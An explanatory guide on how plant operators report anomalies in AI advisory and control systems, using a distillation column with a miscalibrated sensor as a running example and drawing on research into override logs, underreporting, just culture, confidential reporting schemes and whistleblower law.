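- Top temperature 68.0°C. Temperature two trays down 71.5°C. Feed from tank 1, at 85% of the design rate.
- No active or silenced alarms.
- Reflux ratio 2.80 before the report and 3.00 after it. Control mode changed from advisory to manual.
- Readings from all 40 sensors since the restart attached.

**Added by the operator**

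- Expected: "With less reflux the top should be warmer than before the shutdown. It reads the same. The lower thermometer is usually about 2°C above the top one."
- Observed: "The gap is 3.5°C. Lab purity has gone 99.7, 99.6, 99.5, 99.4%. Steam is down about 5% at the same feed rate. No odd noise or smell."
- Done: "Rejected the advice, set reflux to 3.0 by hand and sent product to the off-spec tank. Asked for an extra lab sample. I had accepted all the advice earlier in the shift."
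- Recent work: "Top temperature sensor refitted during the shutdown."
- Possible cause: "Top sensor reading low? Not checked yet. The 72°C alarm uses the same sensor."

The operator's part takes a few minutes to type. A busy operator could write only "Gap 3.5, usually 2. Top sensor refitted in shutdown", and an instrument technician would still know where to start.

### Which route to use

| Route | Best use | Main weakness |
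|---|---|---|
| Button on the control screen | Any surprise, because it saves the readings at once | Achieves nothing if nobody receives the flag |
| Override with a reason code | Advice that the operator rejects | Leaves no trace of wrong advice that the operator follows |
| Shift log | Telling the next crew what to watch | Engineers may not read it |
| Supervisor | Problems that need help now | A conversation may leave no record |
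| Safety representative | Repeated problems, or ones a supervisor has dismissed | Slower, and may lack the process data |
| Channel outside the line of command | Concerns that an operator can't safely raise with a manager | Too slow for a live problem |

However an operator reports an anomaly, the report should go into the same numbered record, so that an engineer can connect a remark in the shift log with an override two days earlier.

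AIChE tells workers not to assume that shift logs are enough to communicate a near miss, because a plant generates so much data that people may overlook the entry. It is unclear whether shift handovers lower reporting rates, as research seems to be lacking, but they can certainly hide a slow change. In the column example, the reflux ratio fell by 0.2 over 12 eight-hour shifts, or less than 0.02 a shift. A handover should therefore include open anomaly reports and the trend since the last maintenance, as well as the current readings.

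### Overrides as unspoken reports

An operator who rejects a system's advice signals disagreement, even without filing a report. Hospitals have studied such signals closely because doctors and nurses override many computer alerts. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, read the comments staff typed when overriding alerts at an American hospital group. Of the 282 alert rules in use, 120 had at least ten comments. Of these 120, the researchers found that 62 were broken and another 13 needed improvement, together 26.6% of all 282 rules.

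One rule, which warned of low potassium in patients on a heart drug, went off wrongly when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. After the repair, its weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. The wording of staff comments helped to identify faulty rules, but how often staff commented did not. When the team ranked the rules by the share of comments with irritated words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 were faulty, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Because these alerts followed written rules, their faults were easier to diagnose than those of a learned system would be.

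Menus of reason codes tend to yield less information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overrides in two Saudi Arabian hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were meaningless characters. Codes may also record the wrong thing. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, the most common codes described what the doctor would do next, such as repeating a blood pressure measurement, while doctors expressed disagreement with the advice in the comments.

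A plant should therefore offer a few codes that describe what is wrong with the advice. The reasons Sun and colleagues found among Alibaba's packers suggest two codes, "I know something the system doesn't" and "too difficult to carry out". "A reading looks wrong" and "not what I expected" would cover much of the rest. The comment box should be optional, because a compulsory one encourages meaningless entries.

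An override doesn't prove that the system was wrong. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts inappropriate. A sudden rise in overrides may also have a cause outside the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) traced one such rise at the Mayo Clinic partly to the end of universal masking for COVID-19. The alert's logic had no errors and had not changed. Dashboards showed the rise, but the researchers had to interview staff to explain it.

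Vendors can also train a system to provoke fewer overrides. Gu and colleagues choose between control policies with this score:

score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × process capability − 0.5 × departure from operators' usual settings

Process capability measures how comfortably the product stays within its limits. When the company removed the last term, the penalty on unfamiliar settings, for six months at one plant, operators overrode 23% of the policies, although all had passed the accuracy tests. The trial covered only 15 policies, and 23% of 15 is not a whole number. Gu and colleagues attribute the overrides to a lack of trust and don't report how often the operators were right. Penalising unfamiliar settings will reduce overrides whether or not the operators are right, so the plant may lose useful warnings along with needless ones.

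The most serious gap in an override log is that it omits wrong advice that operators followed. In the column example, the adviser made about 384 recommendations over four days. More than 300 were wrong, and the operators rejected none. A manager who looked only at overrides would have concluded that the system was working perfectly.

To find such errors, an engineer has to check a random sample of accepted recommendations. Five recommendations drawn at random from the 672 in a week that included those four days would have contained at least one wrong one about 95% of the time. The engineer would still need the second thermometer or the laboratory results to recognise the error.

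## Why workers stay silent and what protects those who report

The operator who filed the sample report admitted accepting all of the adviser's recommendations earlier in the shift. An engineer needs to know this to work out how long the column ran on bad advice, but a manager could use it to blame the operator for the off-spec product. Many workers in this position say nothing, partly because they fear blame and expect nothing to change.

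### How much goes unreported

Nobody appears to have measured how many anomalies operators do not report. The closest evidence concerns injuries and near misses. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies. Across them, between 20% and 91% of workers with a work-related injury or illness did not report it to management or did not claim compensation. The range is wide partly because some studies asked about the past three months and others about a whole career. Most of the studies covered health care or cleaning. In the two studies of construction, which is closer to factory work, 20% of 1,020 apprentice carpenters and 27% of 135 unionised construction workers had not reported an injury or illness.

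Workers report serious injuries more often than minor ones. In Biddle's 2003 study of Michigan workers with job-related pain, 68% filed no compensation claim. The share was 45% among those who lost working time and 27% among those who missed more than seven days. A wrong reflux ratio that an operator corrects in time injures nobody, so it is probably one of the events workers are least likely to report.

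Reporting rates for near misses, which also injure nobody, depend on whether researchers count people or events. Yamamoto, Nagata and colleagues surveyed Japanese employees online in March 2022 for *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* (2024). Of the 6,420 who had experienced a near miss in the past year, 21% had not told their company. This figure is not directly comparable with the one from the Dutch chemical plant, where operators would have reported only three of the 33 errors in their diaries. The Japanese survey counted people, so someone who had ten near misses and reported one counts as having reported.

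*Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* surveyed Chinese operating-room nurses. Of the 1,551 nurses who had seen a near miss in the past year, 79% had seen at least two, but only 18% had formally reported at least two. More than two-thirds had formally reported none.

### Fear, effort and futility

The reasons Kyung and colleagues found for not reporting include fear, the time and effort involved, not knowing how to report, and distrust of what would follow. Many workers also regarded their injuries as minor or as part of the job. The apprentice carpenters reported injuries less often where injured workers were disciplined. They reported more often where injury-free work was rewarded, although critics expect such rewards to discourage reporting because the whole crew may lose its reward if one worker reports an injury. The result on rewards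 comes from a single survey and doesn't show that they caused the additional reporting.

Fear is common in some workplaces and apparently rare in others. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, 44.8% of the 232 nurses who had failed to report an exposure strongly agreed that they feared blame or a reputation for carelessness. Another reason, given by 42.2%, was fear for their appraisal, contract or promotion, and 36.2% were too busy to leave their clinical duties. But when the nurses had to choose one main reason, only 12.5% chose fear of blame, while 13.8% chose a long or complicated reporting process.

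Fear did not come up in the Dutch diary study. The plant's no-punishment guarantee may explain this, and operators who agree to keep a diary of their own errors may also be less fearful than their colleagues. The diaries don't support the claim that fear of reprisal is a primary reason for silence, though Wei and Heim (2025) cite the study as part of their evidence for it in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

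Workers also stop reporting when nothing comes of their reports. In the Japanese survey, 29.3% of those who had reported a near miss said that the company's response was inadequate, and another 10.4% said there was no response at all. Among the 898 who worked in manufacturing, 42% said the response was inadequate or absent. Compared with workers who received an adequate response, those who received an inadequate one had 1.8 times the odds of often thinking about leaving their job, and those who received none had 2.6 times the odds. Yamamoto and colleagues asked all their questions at one time, so people who already wanted to leave may have judged the response more harshly.

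Nurses interviewed for *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* had submitted detailed reports and never learned what happened to them, while similar errors continued. Some concluded that reporting was pointless. Operators of learned systems are more likely to reach the same conclusion, because these systems' faults come and go. If the reflux adviser is correct again by the time an engineer tests it, the operator looks mistaken and has less reason to report the next anomaly.

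### Penalties for overriding and for following

Operators of a learned system also have to consider how a manager will judge their decision to accept or reject its advice. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam studied this in a laboratory experiment, which Workplace Journal covered in *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (January 2025). Participants acting as decision-makers received an AI recommendation and either followed it or used their own judgement. Other participants, acting as managers, then set the decision-makers' bonuses. Some managers could see all of the recommendations, some only one and some none.

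Managers paid smaller bonuses to people who departed from the AI's advice, even when doing so led to a better result, according to the researchers' press release on ResponseSource. Decision-makers responded by following advice they had reason to think was wrong. Gaskell, in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, adds that managers were especially likely to penalize overrides that ended badly. The press release doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the bonus cuts, so it is evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its strength in a real plant.

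A simple calculation shows how such penalties can silence a well-informed operator. Suppose that either the advice or the operator's alternative is right, and that the operator loses €50 for overriding good advice but only €10 for following bad advice. Overriding then pays only under this condition:

chance that the advice is wrong > 50 / (50 + 10) = 83%

If following wrong advice and overriding correct advice cost the plant the same amount, the plant would want the operator to override whenever the advice is more likely to be wrong than right. Now suppose that the manager also deducts €10 for overrides that turn out well. The operator then loses €10 whether they follow wrong advice or correctly reject it, so they never gain by overriding, however strong the evidence that the advice is wrong.

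Money may not be the only pressure. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) propose that people also give up their own judgement because their workplace treats the algorithm as legitimate, and going against it feels like breaking a norm.

Workers can also fear looking too dependent on the system. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers in July 2025 to sort 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories. Workers chose a category for each picture and then saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time. If the two differed, they could keep their answer or switch. The job paid $10, and scores from a human resources specialist would help determine which 30% of the workers were offered the job again for $20.

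For one group, the specialist saw only how many of each worker's final answers were correct. For another, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist had been told to score them on their expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task. Workers switched on 30.5% of pictures when their switching was private and on 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy was 79.1% when switching was private and 76.4% when it was visible. On average, workers whose switching was visible switched about two fewer times and gave between one and two fewer correct answers.

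Telling a third group that the specialist knew about their strong track record did not remove the effect. Almog also asked workers which quality they wanted their public feedback to emphasise. When the feedback would also show their use of AI, more than twice as many chose confidence in their own judgement.

Their fear was realistic. Almog later had some of the workers score one another, with pay that depended only on a partner's accuracy and their own. On average, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer. Almog's model gives the best response to such an evaluator:

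switch if confidence in one's own answer < chance that the AI is right − penalty per switch

The penalty here is about 0.33, measured in units of one wrong answer. A worker who expected it would switch to a recommendation that is 85% likely to be right only if they were less than about 52% sure of their first answer. Without the penalty, they would switch whenever they were less than 85% sure.

People followed the AI too much in the bonus experiment and too little in Almog's. Both could happen in the same plant. A manager who has just bought an AI adviser may see overrides as resistance, while a veteran shift leader may see acceptance as laziness. Operators therefore have a reason to decide according to who is watching. Neither experiment involved a dangerous process or people who had long worked together, so which pressure is stronger in a control room remains unknown.

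### How an override log becomes a disciplinary record

The override log helps engineers find faults, but it also shows who rejected each recommendation, so it can become a disciplinary record without anyone planning it. A manager asks for the override rate to see whether the adviser is worth its price. The next report breaks the rate down by operator. Someone then sets a target, and a supervisor asks the operators who exceed it to explain themselves.

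Such a comparison can be unfair even between two perfect operators. The reflux adviser in the earlier example was wrong 1% of the time on the usual feed and 40% of the time on an unusual one. Suppose two operators each work 20 shifts in a month, with 32 recommendations per shift, and reject exactly the wrong ones. If one never meets the unusual feed and the other meets it on a single shift, their override rates are 1% and almost 3%, purely because of the roster.

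Operators can reject fewer recommendations without trusting the system more. They can accept a recommendation and change the setting a few minutes later, so the log records agreement that never existed. They can also accept it and say nothing, so the plant runs at a setting they believe is wrong.

Managers still have good reason to examine overrides, because many are mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. When overriding an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. A judge's task differs greatly from an operator's, but a plant that never checks its overrides can't tell which operators override well, or learn from those who are consistently right.

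When a plant checks, it can give each operator the results privately and show managers totals by feed, product and model version. Gaskell quotes the bonus experiment's researchers, who recommend clear rules on when people may override advice, as well as tools that help managers assess the reasons for an override. If such a rule allows an override whenever two instruments disagree, an operator who follows it needs no other justification.

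### Why learning and punishment need separate systems

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and health care, to find lessons for general-purpose AI. They found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs:

| Design choice | For learning | For accountability |
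|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | A body that can't punish | A regulator |
| Who has to report | Nobody, as reports are voluntary | Usually companies, by law |
| What they report | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Mainly serious harm |
| Reporter's identity | Often protected | Usually known to the recipient if the reporter is a company |
| What follows | Analysis and shared lessons | Audits, orders or penalties |

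If a plant had the same people receive reports and discipline operators, operators who reported their own mistakes would be giving evidence to someone who could punish them. Most would probably report only what the plant was going to discover anyway.

A company that faces no penalty may ignore what it learns. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

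This evidence supports holding companies responsible, but has little bearing on whether to punish individual workers. A plant can apply the same distinction internally by treating an operator's report as material for learning and holding a manager responsible for leaving five reports about the same sensor unanswered. After a serious accident, investigators can rely on process data, maintenance records and interviews, and leave voluntary reports out of any disciplinary case.

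### Confidential and anonymous reports

An anonymous report protects the reporter even if the recipient is untrustworthy, but it is hard to follow up. If someone writes anonymously that "the adviser has been odd since the shutdown", an engineer can't ask which reading looked wrong or tell the writer what the investigation found. Wei and Heim also note that anonymous reports may be less reliable, and that some people fear being identified even when a reporting system doesn't ask for their name.

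Confidential reporting allows follow-up because one person knows who the reporter is and agrees not to reveal the name. The protection depends on that person's independence and discretion, so a supervisor who appraises the reporter's work is a poor choice.

Both kinds of protection are weak in a control room, because the data can identify the reporter. If one operator runs the column on each shift, anyone with the roster can identify the operator from a timestamp such as "day 4, 14:32". The engineer needs the model version and the readings, but seldom the exact minute. A recipient outside the plant's line of command could ask for data from the whole week, which covers 21 eight-hour shifts and several crews. This works for a slow fault, such as a sensor that reads low. For a fault that lasted ten minutes, the plant may have to choose between investigating fully and keeping the reporter's identity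 secret, and it should ask the reporter first.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-known confidential scheme is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report hazards and their own mistakes. Reports go to the space agency NASA, which has no power over airlines or licences, rather than to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA analysts can phone the reporter for details. They then remove the identifying information and return the part of the form with the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof of filing.

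Federal rules bar the FAA from using a report in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of those to the authorities without removing names. A separate FAA policy gives people a reason to report their own violations. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as radar data, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person meets four conditions:

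- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

Wei and Heim put the total at more than two million reports since 1975, an average of a little over 40,000 a year. In recent years NASA has received roughly 100,000 a year. The total doesn't measure how often errors happen, since people have most reason to file when they may have broken a rule. Wei and Heim credit the system with regularly warning of hazards and providing information that no other source does. They attribute its success to the protections and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

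The same design did much worse on American railways. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a close-call reporting system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. An independent recipient can protect reporters, but can't make companies take part or act on what they learn.

### CIRAS on British railways

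Britain's railways have a confidential scheme that requires more of the employer. CIRAS, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis Service, began in Scotland in 1996 and became national after the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999, which killed 31 people. It now also serves other transport companies. A report goes through these steps:

1. A worker contacts CIRAS, usually because the employer's own channels have not solved the problem or the worker is afraid to use them.
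2. CIRAS staff interview the worker and write a report without details that could identify the source.
3. They send it to the company responsible, which investigates and replies.
4. CIRAS passes the reply to the worker.

The last two steps address workers' sense of futility as well as their fear. Under the American aviation system, workers get no such individual reply from an airline. But CIRAS is too slow for a live fault and can't order a company to repair anything. A vague reply may also confirm a worker's belief that reporting is useless.

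A single factory could hardly support a scheme like this, but several plants that use the same vendor's system could share one. A shared scheme would hide the reporter among a larger group of operators, and whoever received the reports might notice that several plants had reported the same strange advice. The vendor should not run the scheme alone, because it has a commercial interest in how the reports describe its product.

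### Just culture

Just culture is a policy for deciding when an employer may punish someone for an unsafe act. The psychologist James Reason popularised the idea in the 1990s as a middle course between punishing every error and punishing nothing. European aviation law now has a similar definition, under which front-line staff should not be punished for actions that match their experience and training, but can be for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts.

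A widely used version distinguishes three kinds of behaviour, which might look like this on the distillation column:

| Behaviour | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The operator misreads a gap of 3.5°C as 2.5°C | Support the operator and improve the display |
| Risky habit | The operator accepts advice without comparing the thermometers, as everyone on the crew does | Coach the crew and find out why they skip the check |
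| Recklessness | The operator knowingly disables the 72°C alarm to keep the column running | Discipline |

Investigators often ask whether another operator with the same training and information would have done the same. In the column example, operators on 12 consecutive shifts accepted the falling reflux ratio, so the answer is clearly yes. The operator on the fourth day differed from the others mainly in noticing and reporting the problem. A manager looking for someone to blame for the off-spec product might well choose that operator.

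Just culture often fails when investigators judge what an operator did. Once they know that the top sensor was wrong, the gap between the thermometers looks like an obvious warning, and an ordinary habit looks reckless. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it lies. If the manager who bought the adviser also judges the operator, few operators will trust the result. A panel that includes an experienced operator from another crew would be more credible, especially if it saw the screens as they appeared at the time before learning the outcome.

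The policy also depends on the plant's rules about the system. If operators must follow the system's advice unless a supervisor agrees otherwise, every independent override is a violation, including the correct ones. A plant should settle these rules before it installs the system.

### Stop-work authority

Stop-work authority gives every worker the right to halt a job that looks dangerous without asking permission, and without being punished if the danger turns out not to be real. The cord on Toyota's production lines gives workers a similar power. But stopping a chemical plant costs far more than briefly pausing a production line and can itself be hazardous, so plant workers hesitate to do it.

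Before the 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, staff found a leaking pipe but kept the crude oil unit running while they worked out what to do. The pipe then ruptured, and a cloud of vapour engulfed 19 workers, all of whom escaped. The US Chemical Safety Board found that employees had the authority to stop work but some were reluctant to use it. In 2017 California adopted a refinery safety rule that gives the operator in charge of a unit the authority to shut it down and lets employees report hazards anonymously.

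Such authority normally applies to serious and immediate danger, so it would not cover a reflux ratio that drifts from 3.0 to 2.8. Plants therefore need a second, lower threshold for learned systems, at which any operator may switch the advice off for the rest of the shift. In the column example, this would use about 5% more steam for a few hours, a small loss compared with a tank of off-spec product. Switching the advice off would be less safe where closed-loop control has run for so long that operators are out of practice at running the process by hand.

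It is easy to give workers written authority to stop work, but they learn whether it is real from what happens to the first person who stops something unnecessarily. Others are more likely to act if a supervisor thanks that person and explains what the investigation found. If the supervisor complains about the lost hour instead, the whole crew will learn to wait until they are certain.

### Unions and works councils

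An individual operator has little power to negotiate over who sees an override log, but a union or works council can negotiate this before the system goes into use. The agreement can specify who may see names and how long the plant keeps them, and it can ban the use of override rates in appraisals. It can also give worker representatives a seat on the panel that judges disputed cases.

Aviation has long used such arrangements. Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs some of its voluntary reporting programmes in partnership with unions. In the Aviation Safety Action Program, a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report and decides by consensus how to respond. The company therefore cannot reclassify an honest report as misconduct on its own.

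In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board before using a technical system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An override log linked to names would normally count as such a system. German law also treats an outside expert as necessary when a council has to assess the use of AI, so the council doesn't have to argue that it needs one.

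Fewer than one in ten American manufacturing workers belongs to a union, so most have no one to negotiate for them. Union representatives also have to defend members against dismissal, and may advise them to say as little as possible after an incident. A written promise to keep voluntary reports out of disciplinary cases would reduce the need for that advice.

### What American law protects

American workers have a legal right to report injuries without retaliation, as Kyung and colleagues note. The main protection, section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, prohibits employers from dismissing or otherwise penalising workers for raising a safety or health concern, whether to a manager or to the government. However, a worker has only 30 days after the retaliation to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Workers generally can't sue under this section,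 so if the employer refuses to settle, they depend on the Department of Labor to bring a case.

The right to refuse dangerous work is narrower. The worker must reasonably believe there is a real danger of death or serious injury, have no reasonable alternative, and have too little time to get the hazard corrected through an inspection. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to correct it first.

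These rules concern workers' safety and health, so an operator who reports only that the reflux adviser is spoiling the product may fall outside them. The operator would have a stronger case after reporting that the 72°C alarm uses the faulty sensor, because that is a safety concern. Other federal laws protect employees of carmakers and their suppliers who report vehicle safety defects, and workers who report violations of food or consumer product safety law. Workers have 180 days to complain under these laws. An inspector who reports that a camera passes loose connectors could be protected if the connectors affect the car's safety.

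The National Labor Relations Act also protects employees who act together over working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Two operators who jointly object to the use of override rates in appraisals would probably be protected. The Act does not cover supervisors, which could exclude some shift leaders.

### What European law protects

A 1989 European Union directive on health and safety at work requires workers to tell their employer immediately about any situation they reasonably think poses a serious and immediate danger. Employers may not penalise workers who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. The directive also protects workers who take steps to avert such a danger when they can't reach a superior, unless they act carelessly or negligently.

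The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 adds protection for people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety and the environment. It works as follows:

- Companies with at least 50 workers must have a confidential internal channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of that.
- Workers may go straight to a public authority without using the internal channel first.
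- Workers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. They keep their protection if it turns out to be wrong, and their motives don't matter.
- If an employer penalises someone after a report, the employer has to prove that the penalty had a different cause.

Each country decides whether authorities and companies must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as anyone else who reports.

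From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of the Act. An operator who reports that a plant is ignoring its legal duties for a high-risk system can then claim protection, if those duties already apply, since the Act introduces them in stages. But most anomalies are not breaches. A model can give wrong advice even when the vendor and the plant have followed every rule, and a model that only advises on saving steam may not count as high-risk. An operator who reports only that a reflux ratio looks odd has described neither a serious danger nor a breach of EU law, and has to rely on national employment law and the plant's own promises.

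## How a report leads to a correction

Protection from reprisal makes operators more willing to report, but a report prevents nothing until someone finds the cause and corrects it. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the level gauge on one petrol tank stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005. The official *Buncefield report* describes how supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in a maintenance contractor. The failures did not appear in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. On 11 December it stuck while the tank was filling. The tank overflowed, and the fuel exploded and burned for several days. Courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

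The gauge was conventional, but its fault was intermittent, as faults in learned systems often are. Howard (2013) points out in *The Buncefield Incident* that the gauge was working when the contractor's engineer left, so the visit seemed to have solved the problem. The visit reports mentioned that the main drum bearings needed changing, but nobody changed them.

### Triage

Whoever receives a report first has to judge how much harm the fault could do and whether it is still affecting the process. A plant might set these responses:

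| Possible harm | Fault still acting | Fault no longer acting |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or a release of material | Make the process safe now and call an engineer, day or night | Investigate before anyone switches the system back on |
| Spoiled product or damaged equipment | Restrict the system within the shift | Investigate within days and check what has already left the plant |
| None that anyone can see | Watch the system and investigate in turn | Record the event and look for repeats |

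The sample report on the distillation column seems to belong in the middle of the right-hand column. The operator had rejected the advice and set the reflux by hand, so the adviser was no longer doing damage. But the operator also wrote that the 72°C alarm uses the suspect sensor, so the alarm may sound 1.5°C too late. The report needs an immediate response, and the shift supervisor could have the alarm reset to 70.5°C until someone tests the sensor. To decide whether a fault is still acting, the recipient has to consider everything that depends on the suspected cause, including equipment outside the learned system.

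Triage should also count repeat reports about the same equipment. Each time the Buncefield gauge stuck, the problem looked minor and brief. If a third report within a month had automatically led to an investigation, one would have started about 11 weeks before the explosion, assuming the failures were evenly spaced.

All this takes staff time. Even a simple scheme needs people to follow up reports, reply to reporters and carry out at least a limited investigation when a report calls for one, according to a World Health Organization guideline cited in *Incident reporting systems*, a study of two hospital divisions.

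### Interim measures and who may order them

An investigation can take days, so the plant usually has to restrict the system before anyone knows the cause. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to set thresholds at which control returns to a conventional system, and to include instructions for bypassing the AI in their safety and incident procedures. They also advise plants to agree with vendors on when the plant may disable AI features. A plant that waits until after an anomaly to settle this may be unable to switch off one feature without losing others.

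A workable division of authority might be:

| Measure | When it fits | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower operating range | The advice is wrong only under known conditions, such as one feed | Process engineer, or the shift supervisor at night |
| Advice only | A closed-loop system makes doubtful moves that operators can judge for themselves | Shift supervisor |
| Conventional or manual control | The cause is unknown, or the model's inputs may be wrong | Any operator for the rest of the shift, and the supervisor for longer |

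Switching a system from closed-loop control to an advisory role helps less than it seems to. The adviser on the column could only make recommendations, yet operators accepted its wrong ones for four days. The switch works when operators have an independent way to judge each recommended move.

Lifting a restriction should require more authority than imposing one, because lifting it too early can do more damage than keeping it too long. The process engineer should review the evidence before approving the return to normal operation, and the software should record who approved it. A restriction is weak if anyone can remove it without leaving a record. At Buncefield, all control room staff could change any setting in the gauging system, including the alarms, though the investigators found no sign that this contributed to the accident.

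Each restriction also needs an owner and a review date. By the first week of April 2004, staff at Buncefield knew that the independent high-level switch on the same tank was not working. The depot kept using the tank and did not fit a new switch until 1 July.

### Sorting the cause

An engineer can usually place an anomaly under one of five causes, although more than one may apply:

| Cause | What the engineer finds | Usual correction |
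|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The advice becomes sensible when the true reading replaces the recorded one | Repair the sensor and add a check on its readings |
| Process change | The readings are right, but the feed or equipment no longer matches the training data | Restrict the operating range, then retrain |
| Model | The readings are right and conditions are familiar, but the advice is still wrong | Report it to the vendor and retrain or redesign |
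| Interface | The model's output was right, but the screen hid it, delayed it or made it easy to misread | Change the display |
| Misunderstanding | The advice was right and clearly displayed, but the operator expected something else | Explain the advice and improve training |

Interface faults are easy to overlook because the stored data look correct. On the night of the Buncefield explosion, the display for the overflowing tank was at or near the back of a stack of four other windows.

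An engineer should conclude "misunderstanding" only after ruling out the other four conclusions. It is the most tempting one because it closes the case without any work on the equipment. A misunderstanding isn't a failing in the operator who made the report, and a clear explanation can teach them something about the model.

A timeline can narrow the search for a cause. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025), in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, propose one for factory inspection that marks workers' corrections alongside the anomalies the software detects. They have not yet tested the design. On the column, a timeline that also included maintenance would show that a technician refitted the top sensor just before the recommended reflux began to fall.

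### Replaying the column's data

To replay an anomaly, an engineer feeds the recorded inputs into the same version of the model, away from the plant. For the sample report, the engineer uses version 4.2 and the readings from 14:32 on day 4. The adviser calculates a correction to the current reflux ratio, so the engineer leaves that ratio at 2.80 and varies only the 40 sensor readings.

The first run uses the inputs exactly as recorded and gives 2.80, the value the operator saw. A different result would have suggested a display fault, an incomplete log or the wrong model version. This test is less conclusive for a language model, since developers usually build some randomness into its answers. The engineer would have to run the same request many times and count how often the error appears.

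Next, the engineer changes one reading at a time:

| Change to the recorded inputs | Recommended reflux ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 2.80 |
| Feed rate from 85% to 80% of the design rate | 2.78 |
| Lower thermometer from 71.5°C to its usual 70.0°C | 2.81 |
| Each of 37 other readings to its value before the shutdown | 2.78 to 2.82 |
| Top temperature to its value before the shutdown, 68.0°C | 2.80 |
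| Top temperature to 69.5°C | 3.00 |

The fifth row shows how this method can fail. By day 4 the faulty sensor was displaying its usual 68.0°C, so resetting the reading to its usual value changes nothing. An engineer who tried only normal values would have concluded that the only faulty sensor was working. The last row uses an estimate from another instrument. The lower thermometer read 71.5°C and is normally 2.0°C warmer than the top, which suggests a true top temperature of 69.5°C. With that estimate, the model recommends the ratio that gave good product before the shutdown.

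Replay shows that an error in the top sensor would explain the advice, but it doesn't show that the sensor is wrong. The lower thermometer might be reading 1.5°C high instead. In that case the top of the column really was unusually cool after the shutdown, the advice to save steam was right, and purity should have settled near its normal 99.8%. The laboratory measured 99.4%, which suggests that the top sensor is the one in error.

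An instrument technician then checks the sensor against a reference thermometer. The operator returned the reflux to 3.0 several hours earlier, so the reference reads 68.0°C, while the sensor reads 66.5°C. The technician finds that the sensor is not fully inside its protective sleeve and pushes it in, after which the two readings match.

The engineer can now rerun all 384 recommendations from the four days with the top temperature raised by 1.5°C. More than 300 change noticeably. Those from the hours when the feed came from the other tank hardly change, which explains why the fault seemed to disappear. The plant can also use the results to identify which product to test again. They don't show what purity the column would have reached with better advice, because more reflux would also have changed all the later temperatures.

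Changing one input at a time can miss a fault that affects two sensors together, such as damage to a card that carries both signals. Forty inputs make 780 pairs, which a computer can test quickly.

### Corrections that last

Repairing the sensor solves the immediate problem, but another sensor could fail in the same way. The plant should also add a check that blocks the model's advice when two of its input readings disagree.

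The column's written operating range, which allows a gap of 1.5 to 2.5°C between the thermometers, is too narrow to use as the software's limits. The gap's standard deviation is 0.25°C, so if the gap is normally distributed, about 4.6% of healthy readings fall outside that range. At 32 recommendations a shift, the software would withhold about three good ones every two shifts. With limits of 1.0 and 3.0°C, it would withhold a good recommendation only about once in 500 shifts and would still catch the faulty gap of 3.5°C. Real readings rarely follow a normal distribution exactly, so an engineer should test the limits on old data first.

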